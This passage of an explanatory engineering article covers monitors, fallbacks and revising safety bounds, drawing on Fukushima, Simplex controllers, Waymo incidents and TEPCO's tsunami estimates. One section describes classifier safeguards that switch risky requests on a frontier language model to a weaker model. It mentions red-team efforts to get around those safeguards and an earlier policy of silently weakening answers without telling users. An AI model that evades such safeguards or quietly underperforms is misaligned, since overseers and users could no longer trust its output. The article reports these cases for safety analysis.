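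The operators of Unit 1 did not know whether its isolation condenser, which cools the reactor by condensing its steam, was still running. According to the National Research Council, it had most likely stopped cooling the reactor effectively when the power failed. A control circuit monitored for burst pipes and closed the condenser's valves if it detected one. When the circuit lost power, it closed the valves as if a pipe had burst, and this shut down the cooling.

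The operators took about three hours to realise that the condenser was not working, and the staff in the plant's emergency centre took until almost midnight. A misleading gauge added to the delay. At 21:19 it showed water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel, when the real level was probably lower. The gauge worked by comparing the weight of water in the reactor with that in a reference pipe to estimate the level. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) explains that water in the reference pipe can boil during a long loss of power, which makes the gauge read too high. The gauge was accurate in normal operation, but its error during the accident made the reactor look safer than it was.

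At Unit 2 the staff made the opposite mistake. Its cooling system was running, and continued to run for almost three days, but nobody could see this from the control room. The emergency centre at first believed Unit 2 was in more serious trouble than Unit 1. At about 22:00, workers went into the reactor building and read the water level, which was 3.4 metres above the fuel. Unit 3 kept its batteries, so its operators could follow the pressure and water level. They lost the water-level reading on the evening of 12 March, when its power supply ran down.

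Workers eventually used car batteries to temporarily restore some instruments. The IAEA concludes that every plant needs a small set of essential instruments, chosen in advance and protected so that they work under all circumstances. It is also useful for a software monitor to send a regular signal that it is still running, so that operators do not mistake a failed monitor for one that has detected no problems. Both measures help only if the monitor's power supply and network connection can survive the event it is meant to detect.

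### Assumptions that no monitor can observe

A monitor cannot report something that it has no way to represent. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car turning left across a junction where a pedestrian may be hidden from view. If the car's world model leaves out that possibility, better calibration of its probabilities will not add it. The article is a proposal without measurements, but its argument does not depend on any. The car can still monitor something more limited, such as how much of the crossing it can see, if its designers thought of hidden pedestrians.

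Probabilities are also impossible to observe in the moment. A gauge can show that the water is below 4 metres now, but not whether the yearly chance of exceeding 4 metres is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. Independence is impossible to observe in the moment too, since two brakes that both work every day provide almost no evidence about whether they would fail together.

An attacker may make an assumption false and hide the evidence. For example, if a company assumes that nobody has copied its model's weights, an access log with no suspicious entries doesn't prove this, because a thief may have known how to avoid the log.

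Sometimes a violation becomes visible only when it is too late to prevent the accident. If a reactor vessel ruptures, the assumption that it would not rupture fails just as the accident begins. Engineers therefore inspect the vessel for cracks, which can appear years before a rupture. If an assumption has no such early sign, the evidence for it has to be gathered before the system starts operating, and the list of assumptions should state that operators will get no warning if it fails.

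## Responding when a bound is exceeded

An alarm achieves nothing until a person or a mechanism responds to it. Engineers usually have four options, starting with the one that interferes least:

| Response | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced function | A car slows down in heavy rain | Enough margin at the lower speed |
| Hand over to a fallback | A simple controller takes over from a neural network | A fallback that still works, and time to switch |
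| Stop | A delivery robot halts in a corridor | A stopped state that is safe |
| Improvise with prepared resources | A crew connects portable pumps at a power plant | Hours or days, trained people, and equipment that survived |

The choice of response depends heavily on whether the system has a safe state it can reach. A delivery robot is nearly always safe when it stands still, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a reactor needs cooling long after it has shut down. The choice also depends on how much time is left and whether the response relies on conditions that no longer hold. In the Spanish blackout, load shedding, which is designed for a shortage of power, made the high voltage worse.

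A "fail-safe" default can be wrong. At Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, the loss of power shut the cooling valves. Unit 2 kept its cooling, and the National Research Council thinks this was because the flood cut the power to that unit's valves before a similar circuit could close them.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers developed a standard design for handing over, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

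- An advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network.
- A baseline controller is simpler and more cautious, and engineers have proved that it is safe from a known set of starting states.
- A decision module chooses between them at every step.

The advanced controller runs only while the baseline controller could still recover. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe for ever, whatever the environment does within its bounds. Suppose the system is in state $x$, the advanced controller proposes the command $u$, and $f(x,u,w)$ is the state that follows under disturbance $w$. The decision module accepts the command only if

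$$f(x,u,w) \in R \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

Otherwise the baseline controller takes over. It can still succeed, because the same test at the previous step ensured that $x$ was in $R$. Checking only that the next state is safe would not be enough. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

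The machine from the control example, whose position must stay within 3 units of 0, illustrates the test. Suppose it has a fallback that can move it up to 1.5 units back toward 0 per step, using a motor that consumes too much power for everyday work. If disturbances never exceed 1.5, this fallback can keep the machine safe from any position up to 3 units from 0, so $R$ is the whole safe range. An advanced controller may then move the machine anywhere within 1.5 units of 0. The decision module accepts a move to 1.4, because the worst result is 2.9, and rejects a move to 1.8, which could end at 3.3.

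Proving that the baseline controller is safe can be difficult, and requiring a proof rules out many controllers that work well in practice. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces this proof with a check during operation. The baseline controller proposes a complete plan for what to do after the advanced controller's next command, such as braking to a standstill. The decision module simulates the command followed by the plan. If the system stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe, the module accepts the command and stores the plan. Otherwise, it carries out the plan it stored one step earlier, which it has already checked.

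A bad plan from the baseline controller can therefore reduce performance but not safety, as long as the system starts with a good plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove this and apply the method to teams of robots and to groups of F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions. The method requires the simulation to finish within every control step and the model behind it to be right.

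Both versions protect mainly against a faulty controller. They protect against the environment only up to the bounds used in the test, because a larger disturbance can carry the system out of $R$ before the baseline controller takes over. In a system with many parts, each part's surroundings also include the other parts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each part's switching test from that part's assumptions about its surroundings, so a part that breaks another part's assumption can undermine that part's test.

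### The time budget

A handover also has to happen soon enough. If $t_{\text{recover}}$ is the time from the exceedance until the fallback can no longer save the system, then

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{switch}} \le t_{\text{recover}}.$$

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 20 metres, or one second. If its sensors take 0.3 seconds to detect the obstacle, its software 0.2 seconds to decide and its brakes 0.3 seconds to engage, it stops 4 metres short of it. If a remote operator needed 5 seconds to respond, the car would travel 100 metres before it braked.

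On a wet road, the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared. It then needs 50 metres to stop and has half a second to spare, so the same equipment is too slow. Designers should calculate the budget for the conditions in which they expect to use the fallback, since those conditions often shorten the budget.

In the control example, the original controller removes up to 1 unit per step, and the position can pass 1 only if a disturbance has exceeded its bound. A monitor can therefore detect a constant disturbance above 1 after the first step. The stronger fallback, which removes up to 1.5, gives these results:

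| Constant disturbance | Original controller alone | Fallback takes over after step 1 | Last chance for a successful switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Fails at step 11 | Never passes 1.2 | After step 10 |
| 1.5 | Fails at step 5 | Never passes 1.5 | After step 4 |
| 2 | Fails at step 3 | Fails at step 4 | None |

For a disturbance of 1.2, the designer has nine steps to confirm the alarm and switch to the fallback. For a disturbance of 2, the fallback gains one step of delay, or none if the switch comes one step late. Even a short delay can be valuable if it gives people nearby time to get out of the way.

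### Driverless cars in a power cut

When a driverless car cannot continue, it usually stops. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (The Business Journal, 2025), and traffic lights across the city went dark. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

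Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for a confirmation check before they cross. Waymo said that its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, but that the outage had caused a spike in confirmation requests and the backlog had delayed some of the answers.

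Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is less clear if the software relies on quick answers from a remote team. A car that asks for help at one confusing intersection behaves sensibly, but the arrangement assumes few cars will need help at the same time.

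A surge in requests can overwhelm remote assistants, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and ten remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds per request and so can answer 1,200 requests an hour between them. If each car asks for help about once an hour, the assistants can keep up, and only about ten cars are waiting at any moment. If a blackout makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the assistants can release only 20 cars a minute, so 200 cars are moving at any moment and 800 are waiting.

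Remote help can also depend on systems that have just failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Stopping may be the safest choice for each car but still endanger a city when many cars do it at once. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the affected city, and Axios warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a flood or fire.

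In the standard vocabulary for automated driving, a "minimal risk condition" is the state a car should reach when it cannot complete its trip. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that this term needs a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says that cars stopping in intersections and active traffic lanes show why. Such a standard might require the car to leave the traffic lane before it stops.

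A fleet operator could also set a limit on how many cars may be waiting in traffic lanes at once, and test whether it can stay within that limit when every signal in a district fails. It could keep extra assistants on call, or send fewer cars out when a storm threatens the power supply. Waymo chose to improve how its software handles outages. If cars ask for confirmation less often, fewer will get stuck, but a car that misjudges an intersection is more likely to drive into it.

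### The freeway incidents of November 2026

Stopping is harder to justify on a freeway, where the traffic behind may be travelling at 100 kilometres an hour. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes a separate incident on Highway 280, in which a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

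The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". The entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo complied and voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

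These cars apparently failed to detect that they had to respond at all, so a better way of stopping would not have kept them out of the closure. Once inside, a car may have no good option, because driving on can endanger road workers and standing still can block their equipment.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also says the freeway incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

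That record is strong evidence about ordinary driving, but it does not contradict the DMV, because an average over all driving reveals little about a rare situation. If one mile in 10,000 passes an active construction closure, 270 million miles include only 27,000 beside closures. Even if nobody had been hurt in those 27,000 miles, the injury rate there could still be as high as 1 in 9,000 miles. The repeated incidents are evidence about construction zones specifically.

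The ban lets the fleet as a whole keep operating with reduced function. It removes freeways from the operational design domain, while the cars still carry passengers on city streets. This is reasonable when the problem is confined to one part of the domain and passengers can use slower roads. However, construction crews also work on city streets, so the problem may not be confined to freeways.

### The recovery at Fukushima Daini

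At Fukushima Daini, the tsunami disabled every system that carried heat to the sea at three of the four reactors, so stopping the reactors was not enough. The surviving power line and batteries kept the operators' instruments and controls working.

The operators kept the fuel covered with water by using equipment that did not need the lost cooling systems. *Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response* (Kawamura and Narabayashi, 2021) describes the sequence at Unit 1. At first, a pump driven by the reactor's steam supplied water while the operators lowered the pressure. At midnight they switched to a low-pressure water system that was not designed for this purpose but was listed as an alternative in the plant's accident plan.

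This protected the fuel but left the heat inside the plant. The pool that condenses the reactor's steam reached 100 °C early the next morning, and pressure in the containment kept rising. The crew had to restore proper cooling before that pressure reached its limit, and they succeeded 58 hours after the first wave:

| Stage at Unit 1 | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until people could go out safely, then check the damage | 05:00 on 12 March | about 14 hours |
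| Find and deliver motors, cable and power vehicles | 07:00 on 13 March | about 26 hours |
| Replace motors, lay cable and restart cooling | 01:24 on 14 March | about 18 hours |

Military aircraft flew in some of the motors from the manufacturer's stock, and trucks brought others from the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. About 200 people laid roughly 9 kilometres of temporary cable by hand in one day. Masuda (2014), the superintendent of Fukushima Daini, says in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response* that this would normally take 20 people more than a month. The cable connected the pumps to switchboards that had stayed dry and to power vehicles, which needed refuelling every three hours.

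The crew was lucky that the earthquake struck on a Friday afternoon, when many staff were at work, because the maintenance contractors could not reach the site and the staff did most of the repairs themselves. But Kawamura and Narabayashi also credit the crew's habit of preparing the next option while the current one was still working. While some workers restored the cooling, others prepared to release steam from the containment, though they never needed to.

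At Unit 3 of Fukushima Daiichi, the operators stopped a working high-pressure water pump too early. They shut it off at 02:45 on 13 March because they were worried about damage to it, and planned to use a low-pressure fire pump instead. They then failed to open the valves that would have lowered the reactor's pressure, and could not restart the high-pressure pump. The National Research Council estimates that they had less than two hours to get water in before the core suffered damage. Water injection began at 09:25, more than six hours after the high-pressure pump stopped.

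The high-pressure pump might have failed soon anyway, and the fire pump was probably too weak for the rising pressure. Still, the operators stopped the high-pressure pump without first checking whether their plan could work. Where a system allows it, the old function should keep running until the new one has started.

After the accident, TEPCO stored spare motors and cable at Daini and installed terminals for connecting power vehicles quickly. It also formed teams to replace motors, repair pumps, connect cables and clear debris. Masuda says these teams train once or twice a month. If the spares had been on site in 2011, the crew could have avoided most of the 26 hours it took to find and deliver parts.

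### Portable equipment: FLEX

INPO (2012), the US nuclear operators' safety organisation, similarly concluded that the events at the two Fukushima plants showed a need to prepare for circumstances beyond the design basis. The US industry's programme for doing so is called FLEX, and the US regulator has since required strategies of this kind.

FLEX has three phases. Operators first rely on equipment installed in the plant, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally bring in more from two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix. Standard connectors are an important part of the plan. At Daiichi, workers received 2-volt batteries when they needed 12-volt ones, and portable generators with the wrong voltage and connectors.

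The Nuclear Energy Institute's 2012 guide to FLEX does not ask planners to predict which disaster will cause the trouble. They start from the loss of power and cooling water, whatever the cause. This covers many unforeseen events, but the guide still makes assumptions:

- All reactors on the site lose alternating current and their normal access to cooling water at once.
- The reactors have shut down, and installed equipment that can withstand the hazard still works, including the batteries.
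- Nobody can reach the site from outside for the first six hours, and access remains limited for the rest of the first day.
- Enough portable equipment survives, and the crew can move it to the connection points.

The flood at Daiichi violated the assumption that batteries would be available. Portable generators would still have helped, but the operators of Units 1 and 2 would have had to work without instruments at first.

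The time budget applies here too. Suppose a plant's batteries last eight hours, and its crew needs five hours to clear a path and connect a generator, leaving three hours to spare. At Daini, the danger of further waves kept people indoors for about seven hours. With the same delay, this plant's generator would start four hours after the batteries ran out. The plan therefore needs evidence about how soon people can go outside as well as how fast they can work.

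Preparation also helped at Daiichi, where the surviving generator at Unit 6 could supply power to Unit 5 through a cable that the accident plan had provided for. The National Research Council cites this as evidence that equipment put in place beforehand makes a response more effective.

### Falling back to a weaker language model

A language model's developer can use an older or less capable model as the fallback. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5, whose skills in cybersecurity and biology could help people cause serious harm. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that separate AI systems called classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and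 the user received a notice.

This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers oversensitive and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests. An honest user who triggers a false alarm still gets an answer from a good model.

The arrangement resembles Simplex, but its switching test is weaker. In Simplex, the decision module calculates whether the fallback can still recover, whereas here a classifier judges from the text whether a request is dangerous. If it misses a dangerous request, the stronger model answers instead of the fallback. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a bug bounty found no general way around the safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough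 that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

A weaker model is safer only where the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. If the problem is unfamiliar software or a misleading web page, a less capable model will probably do worse. Switching in the middle of a task is also risky. If a classifier triggers the switch when the stronger model has moved half of a company's records to a new database, the weaker model may be unable to finish the job or undo it. Developers could borrow the rule from Simplex and let the stronger model make a change only if the weaker one, or a simple script, can reverse it.

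The rules have become more complicated since the launch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the fallback model now depends on the subject, and that attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so text written by a stranger can trigger a switch. For developers who connect their own products to Claude, the request stops unless they have set up a fallback.

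Users also need to know when a fallback is active. At launch, Anthropic treated requests about developing advanced AI models differently: according to the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), the safeguards would make Fable 5 less effective without switching models or telling the user. Anthropic reversed this policy after a backlash, as Fortune (2026) reports, and these requests now lead to a visible switch. When limits are hidden, users can't easily tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best attempt, so they can't make a sensible decision about whether to check it or look for help elsewhere.

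Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 because of a US government directive. Classifiers and automatic switching did not help customers whose products depended on that model. A company in this position needs its own fallback, preferably a model from a different supplier, and should test it in advance.

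## Revising a bound when evidence changes: the Fukushima tsunami estimates

New evidence sometimes shows that a bound is too low years before an event exceeds it, which leaves time to change the system. By the spring of 2008, TEPCO's engineers had an estimate that a tsunami could flood part of the Fukushima Daiichi site to a height of 15.7 metres, while the plant was prepared for 5.7 metres. The plant was prepared for 6.1 metres when the tsunami came almost three years later.

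### The estimates from 1966 to 2009

The IAEA and the National Research Council both reconstructed the history of the estimates from TEPCO's records:

| Year | Height at the shore | Data and method | Change at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Tide record of one distant tsunami | Pumps built at 4 m, main buildings at 10 m or higher |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Simulations of known earthquakes | Seawater pumps raised |
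| 2007 | 4.7 m and about 5 m | Scenarios from two prefectures' disaster plans | None |
| 2008 | 8.4 to 10.2 m, with flooding up to 15.7 m | A known earthquake, moved to the trench off Fukushima | None |
| 2008 | 8.7 to 9.2 m | A model of a tsunami in the year 869 | None |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | Seawater pumps raised again |

The first tsunami estimate for Fukushima was 3.122 metres, the height the water reached at a port 50 kilometres south of the site after the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960. TEPCO put the main buildings at 10 metres largely because pumping cooling water to higher ground would have cost more. At Onagawa, a similar study of past tsunamis in 1970 gave an estimate of only 2 to 3 metres, but the owner built the plant at 14.8 metres. Onagawa's later safety therefore owed more to its high ground than to the accuracy of its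 first estimate.

In February 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a method for simulating tsunamis. TEPCO used it to run 145 simulations, varying details such as the position and angle of the faults. The highest simulated wave came from a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, which TEPCO modelled at magnitude 8. The company then raised either the pumps or only their motors, but the IAEA could not establish which.

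The JSCE method used a standard set of earthquake sources based on past tsunamis. The set had no source in the part of the Japan Trench facing the plant, so none of the 145 simulations included an earthquake there. Five months later, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published its experts' view that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench. They put the chance of one somewhere in the zone at about 20% within 30 years.

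TEPCO tested that view in 2008. The experts had not specified a fault model, so the engineers borrowed one from an 1896 earthquake whose tsunami had reached a height of 38 metres further north. They moved it to the trench off Fukushima and applied the JSCE method. The calculated waves reached 10.2 metres at the shore and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres.

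The other 2008 calculation used a model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 that scientists had built from the sand deposits it left. The calculated waves were too low to reach the main buildings but would have submerged the pumps. TEPCO then looked for deposits at five places along the coast. It found some at the two north of the plant and none at the three to the south, and concluded that the model needed more work.

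In 2009, TEPCO raised the pumps again in response to a 0.4-metre increase in the estimated tsunami height. It had made no changes in response to the much larger increases of the year before.

### Why TEPCO asked for more study

In 2006, the regulator told plant owners to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers decided they had to use the government experts' view. After receiving the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate, they began to study breakwaters and sea walls.

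On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the JSCE to study the question and to keep the existing bound until it had finished. TEPCO staff later gave the National Research Council three reasons:

- Nobody had a record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima.
- Neither the JSCE nor government agencies assumed a large tsunami source there.
- The source of the Jogan tsunami was still uncertain.

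TEPCO had support for this position. The government's Central Disaster Management Council had also declined to assume an earthquake where none had occurred before, and other power companies used the same JSCE method.

Testimony from the later trials makes the decision look less scientific. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* quotes the tsunami group's manager as saying he "lost heart" at the meeting. His superior saw the decision as "buying time". Another engineer expected the JSCE to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because he knew of no technical argument against the government experts. A senior manager who had opposed acting on the 15.7-metre figure admitted to prosecutors that he had no particular scientific grounds.

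The decision also blocked other work. In 2009, the civil engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan protective measures. The manager responsible for the equipment's earthquake resistance asked how he could give manufacturers a problem with no agreed water level. The civil engineers could not set one until the JSCE finished its review. The review was due to end in 2012, with a new method to follow in 2013, and any construction would have come after that.

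TEPCO maintains that its measures were appropriate given the knowledge of the time. Its reasons justify doubt about the 15.7-metre estimate, but they are not evidence that 5.7 metres was high enough. The National Research Council found TEPCO's lack of urgency about tsunamis puzzling because the company was acting quickly on earthquakes. After the 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO equipped Daiichi with an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-fighting system that could also inject water into the reactors, both of which helped in 2011.

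### A gap in the record is not a limit

The main error was treating the absence of large earthquakes from the historical record as evidence that they could not happen. The useful records covered a few hundred years, while the IAEA describes 10,000 years as the usual return period for such hazards.

A rough calculation suggests that the gap was weak evidence against the government experts' estimate. A 20% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 134 a year for the whole zone. If a quarter of these earthquakes struck the part facing Fukushima, one would occur there about every 540 years on average. Even if the experts were right, there would then be a 48% chance of finding none in 400 years of records.

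Engineers can compensate for a short record by looking at similar places elsewhere. The IAEA points out that the Japan Trench belongs to the same belt around the Pacific that produced the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile and the magnitude 9.2 earthquake in Alaska in 1964. TEPCO had taken its first tsunami height from the Chilean earthquake without considering that one of similar size might happen off Japan. Studies published in 2007 and 2008 also suggested that a magnitude 9 earthquake was possible wherever one tectonic plate slides beneath another.

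TEPCO did not need to settle the scientific dispute before acting. Suppose its managers had given the government experts only a 10% chance of being right, and expected one in five of the earthquakes off Fukushima to flood the main buildings. The yearly chance of such a flood would still have been about 1 in 27,000. According to Okuyama, nuclear designers generally ignore only events rarer than about 1 in a million a year.

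TEPCO's own studies gave similar figures. In 2004, TEPCO put the chance of a tsunami above the 10-metre ground level at slightly less than 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2008, the estimate was once in tens of thousands of years, and by the end of 2010 it was close to 1 in 10,000 a year. TEPCO did not regard such results as real frequencies because the method was still under development. But an estimate that rises about tenfold in six years is a reason for concern even if each value is unreliable.

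### The cheaper measures

Protecting the harbour from a 10-metre wave might have required a new sea wall. The National Research Council lists less disruptive options, such as sealing the entrances to buildings, moving generators, batteries and switchgear higher, or installing spare equipment on higher ground. Okuyama adds providing portable power supplies and training staff to use them.

The owner of the Tokai Daini plant took some of these steps while TEPCO waited. After the plant's prefecture published a new tsunami scenario in 2007, the company raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps. Between December 2008 and September 2009, it also fitted waterproof doors and other barriers to the buildings for 33 million yen.

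Even TEPCO's probabilities would have justified spending that much. If the yearly chance of a flood above 10 metres was 1 in 30,000 and such a flood was almost certain to cause a meltdown, the chance of such an accident during a five-year study was about 1 in 6,000. If the accident cost 13.3 trillion yen, the amount a court later awarded against four former executives, the expected loss over those five years was about 2.2 billion yen. A measure costing 33 million yen would have paid for itself if it prevented 1.5% of such accidents. One costing a billion yen would have had to prevent 45%, although it would also have protected the plant after the study ended.

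Nobody can be sure that these measures would have prevented the meltdowns. The water around the main buildings in 2011 was up to 5.5 metres deep, but the 2008 calculation had predicted at most 2.6 metres, so doors designed for that depth might have burst. The National Research Council thinks that such measures might at least have reduced the damage and given operators more time to restore power.

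### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the 2008 estimate made the accident foreseeable. The Supreme Court of Japan (2022) called it a reasonable estimate with a sufficient safety margin, but held that the government was not liable, because ordering TEPCO to act on the estimate would probably not have prevented the accident. In the calculation, water entered from the south-east, but in 2011 a large volume also came over the eastern side. The close match between the predicted 15.7 metres and the 15.5 metres the flood reached was therefore partly a coincidence.

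The court reasoned that TEPCO would have built a sea wall because that was the normal response in Japan at the time. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, objects in *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* that the judges avoided a clear ruling on foreseeability.

A month later, in a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court found the government experts' assessment scientifically reliable. The court also found that TEPCO could have made the main buildings watertight in about two years, which would have been in time for the tsunami.

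Higher courts took the opposite view in 2025. In March, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two executives in the criminal case, finding that the assessment was not reliable enough for them to foresee a tsunami of that size (Newsday). In June, the Tokyo High Court cancelled the order to pay damages. Its presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment did not justify requiring rapid construction work (Nuclear Engineering International). The shareholders' lawyer said he would appeal to the Supreme Court.

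Courts still order TEPCO to compensate evacuees, because Japanese law makes a plant's operator liable without proof of fault. In September 2026, a court in Osaka awarded 103 people about 90 million yen from TEPCO but nothing from the government, following the 2022 ruling (Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026)).

These rulings are a poor guide to when an engineer should act. The courts were reluctant to accept the assessment as reliable, so they did not find the tsunami predictable enough to require TEPCO to stop the plant (Chuo University, 2024). Much weaker evidence is enough to justify sealing a door, which costs far less than shutting down a plant.

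### What Japan's rules lacked

In March 2011, the tsunami height in Daiichi's licence was still 3.1 metres. TEPCO had made every later revision voluntarily and never formally submitted the results to the regulator. The regulator knew these results existed but did not review them. According to the IAEA, the regulator did not notice until the accident that the estimate had nearly doubled in 2002.

Japanese plants had to carry out a safety review every ten years, but owners did not have to submit the results or reconsider the design and external hazards. The regulator also had no legal power to make an existing plant meet a new standard for matters covered by its original permit. It could only ask owners to check their plants, as it did in 2006. By the end of 2010, it had received reports for three of Daiichi's reactors, but they left out tsunamis, and it expected the tsunami assessments by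 2016. On 7 February 2011, it approved another ten years of operation for Unit 1 after a review that concentrated on ageing equipment.

TEPCO's record suggests a weakness in any voluntary system. The company acted when it could respond by raising some pumps, but delayed when a new estimate implied that the whole site was at risk. A large increase in an estimate gives the owner the most reason to question it, because accepting it would be expensive, but it also makes delay most dangerous.

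Japan has since changed its rules so that the new regulator can apply current standards to existing plants. Since December 2013, owners have also had to reassess each plant's safety after its periodic inspection and submit the results.

### The American dispute over new hazards

The United States already had a rule on compulsory upgrades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a change at an existing plant, whatever the cost, if adequate protection of the public requires it. It can also order a change if it brings a substantial safety benefit that justifies the cost.

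In March 2012, the NRC told every plant owner to recalculate flood and earthquake hazards using the methods for new reactors. If a new value exceeded the design basis, the owner had to describe any interim measures and its plans for further analysis. TEPCO had taken no interim measures in 2008.

The new values did not automatically replace the old design basis. In 2016, NRC staff proposed a rule requiring plants to consider the re-evaluated hazards when protecting their emergency equipment, including the portable pumps and generators of the FLEX programme. The commissioners removed this requirement in January 2019 by three votes to two. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.155, makes the emergency strategies permanent but requires owners to protect the equipment only against hazards as large as those in the original design basis.

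The majority argued that the staff had not shown that a requirement for all plants would meet the NRC's test for compulsory upgrades. The NRC was still reviewing each site and could order changes where they were justified. The two dissenting commissioners, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, objected that owners could now base their preparations on decades-old flood and earthquake estimates, even though the NRC had just made them calculate new ones.

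The majority's approach avoids unnecessary work at plants with plenty of margin. But a plant could have a design flood of 3 metres, a re-evaluated flood of 5 metres, and emergency pumps stored at 4 metres. Storing the pumps there meets the rule, but the larger flood would disable them when the crew needed them. Under the 2019 rule, the NRC has to establish that such a plant needs a change, whereas the rejected version would have made the owner deal with the problem by default.

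The NRC's staff now has a standing process for collecting and assessing new information about natural hazards. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office found that the NRC still relied mainly on historical data instead of climate projections, which matters for hazards such as rainfall. In May 2025, a presidential order directed the NRC to issue final revised regulations by November 2026, so the current wording of the 2019 rule is worth checking before relying on it.

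### Deciding in advance how a bound will change

The National Research Council's main lesson from Fukushima is that owners and regulators must actively look for new information about hazards and act on it. An organisation is more likely to do so if it decides how before it knows what acting on the information will require.

Each bound can have an expiry date, after which the guarantee lapses unless somebody renews it. This reverses the usual default, under which an old number remains valid until someone proves it wrong. The date should allow for the time a repair takes:

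$$t_{\text{expiry}} = t_{\text{limit}} - t_{\text{repair}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{limit}}$ is the time until conditions are expected to reach the bound, and $t_{\text{repair}}$ is the time needed to study, build and test something better. If a rising sea will reach the bound in 30 years and a new wall takes 10, the old bound should expire in 20 years.

Some evidence arrives suddenly, so an organisation also needs triggers. TEPCO could have decided in 2002 to take protective measures within six months of any tsunami estimate, from a government body or its own engineers, that exceeded the ground level of the main buildings. The managers could still have rejected the estimate later, but they could not have waited for experts to agree before acting.

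A sensitive trigger will sometimes be set off by a mistake, so the first response should be cheap and easy to reverse, such as sealing doors or bringing in a portable generator while the study continues. The study also needs a deadline, and the temporary protection should stay in place if the study overruns.

Finally, a named person must have the duty, the authority and the budget to act. At TEPCO, the people who understood the tsunami hazard could not order changes to the reactors, while the people with that authority were waiting for someone else to give them an estimate. The manager of the civil engineers later testified that he had thought it was nobody's fault, or partly his own. The named person should be able to reject a warning only if they record the reason and a date to reconsider it.

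### Bounds that move in months

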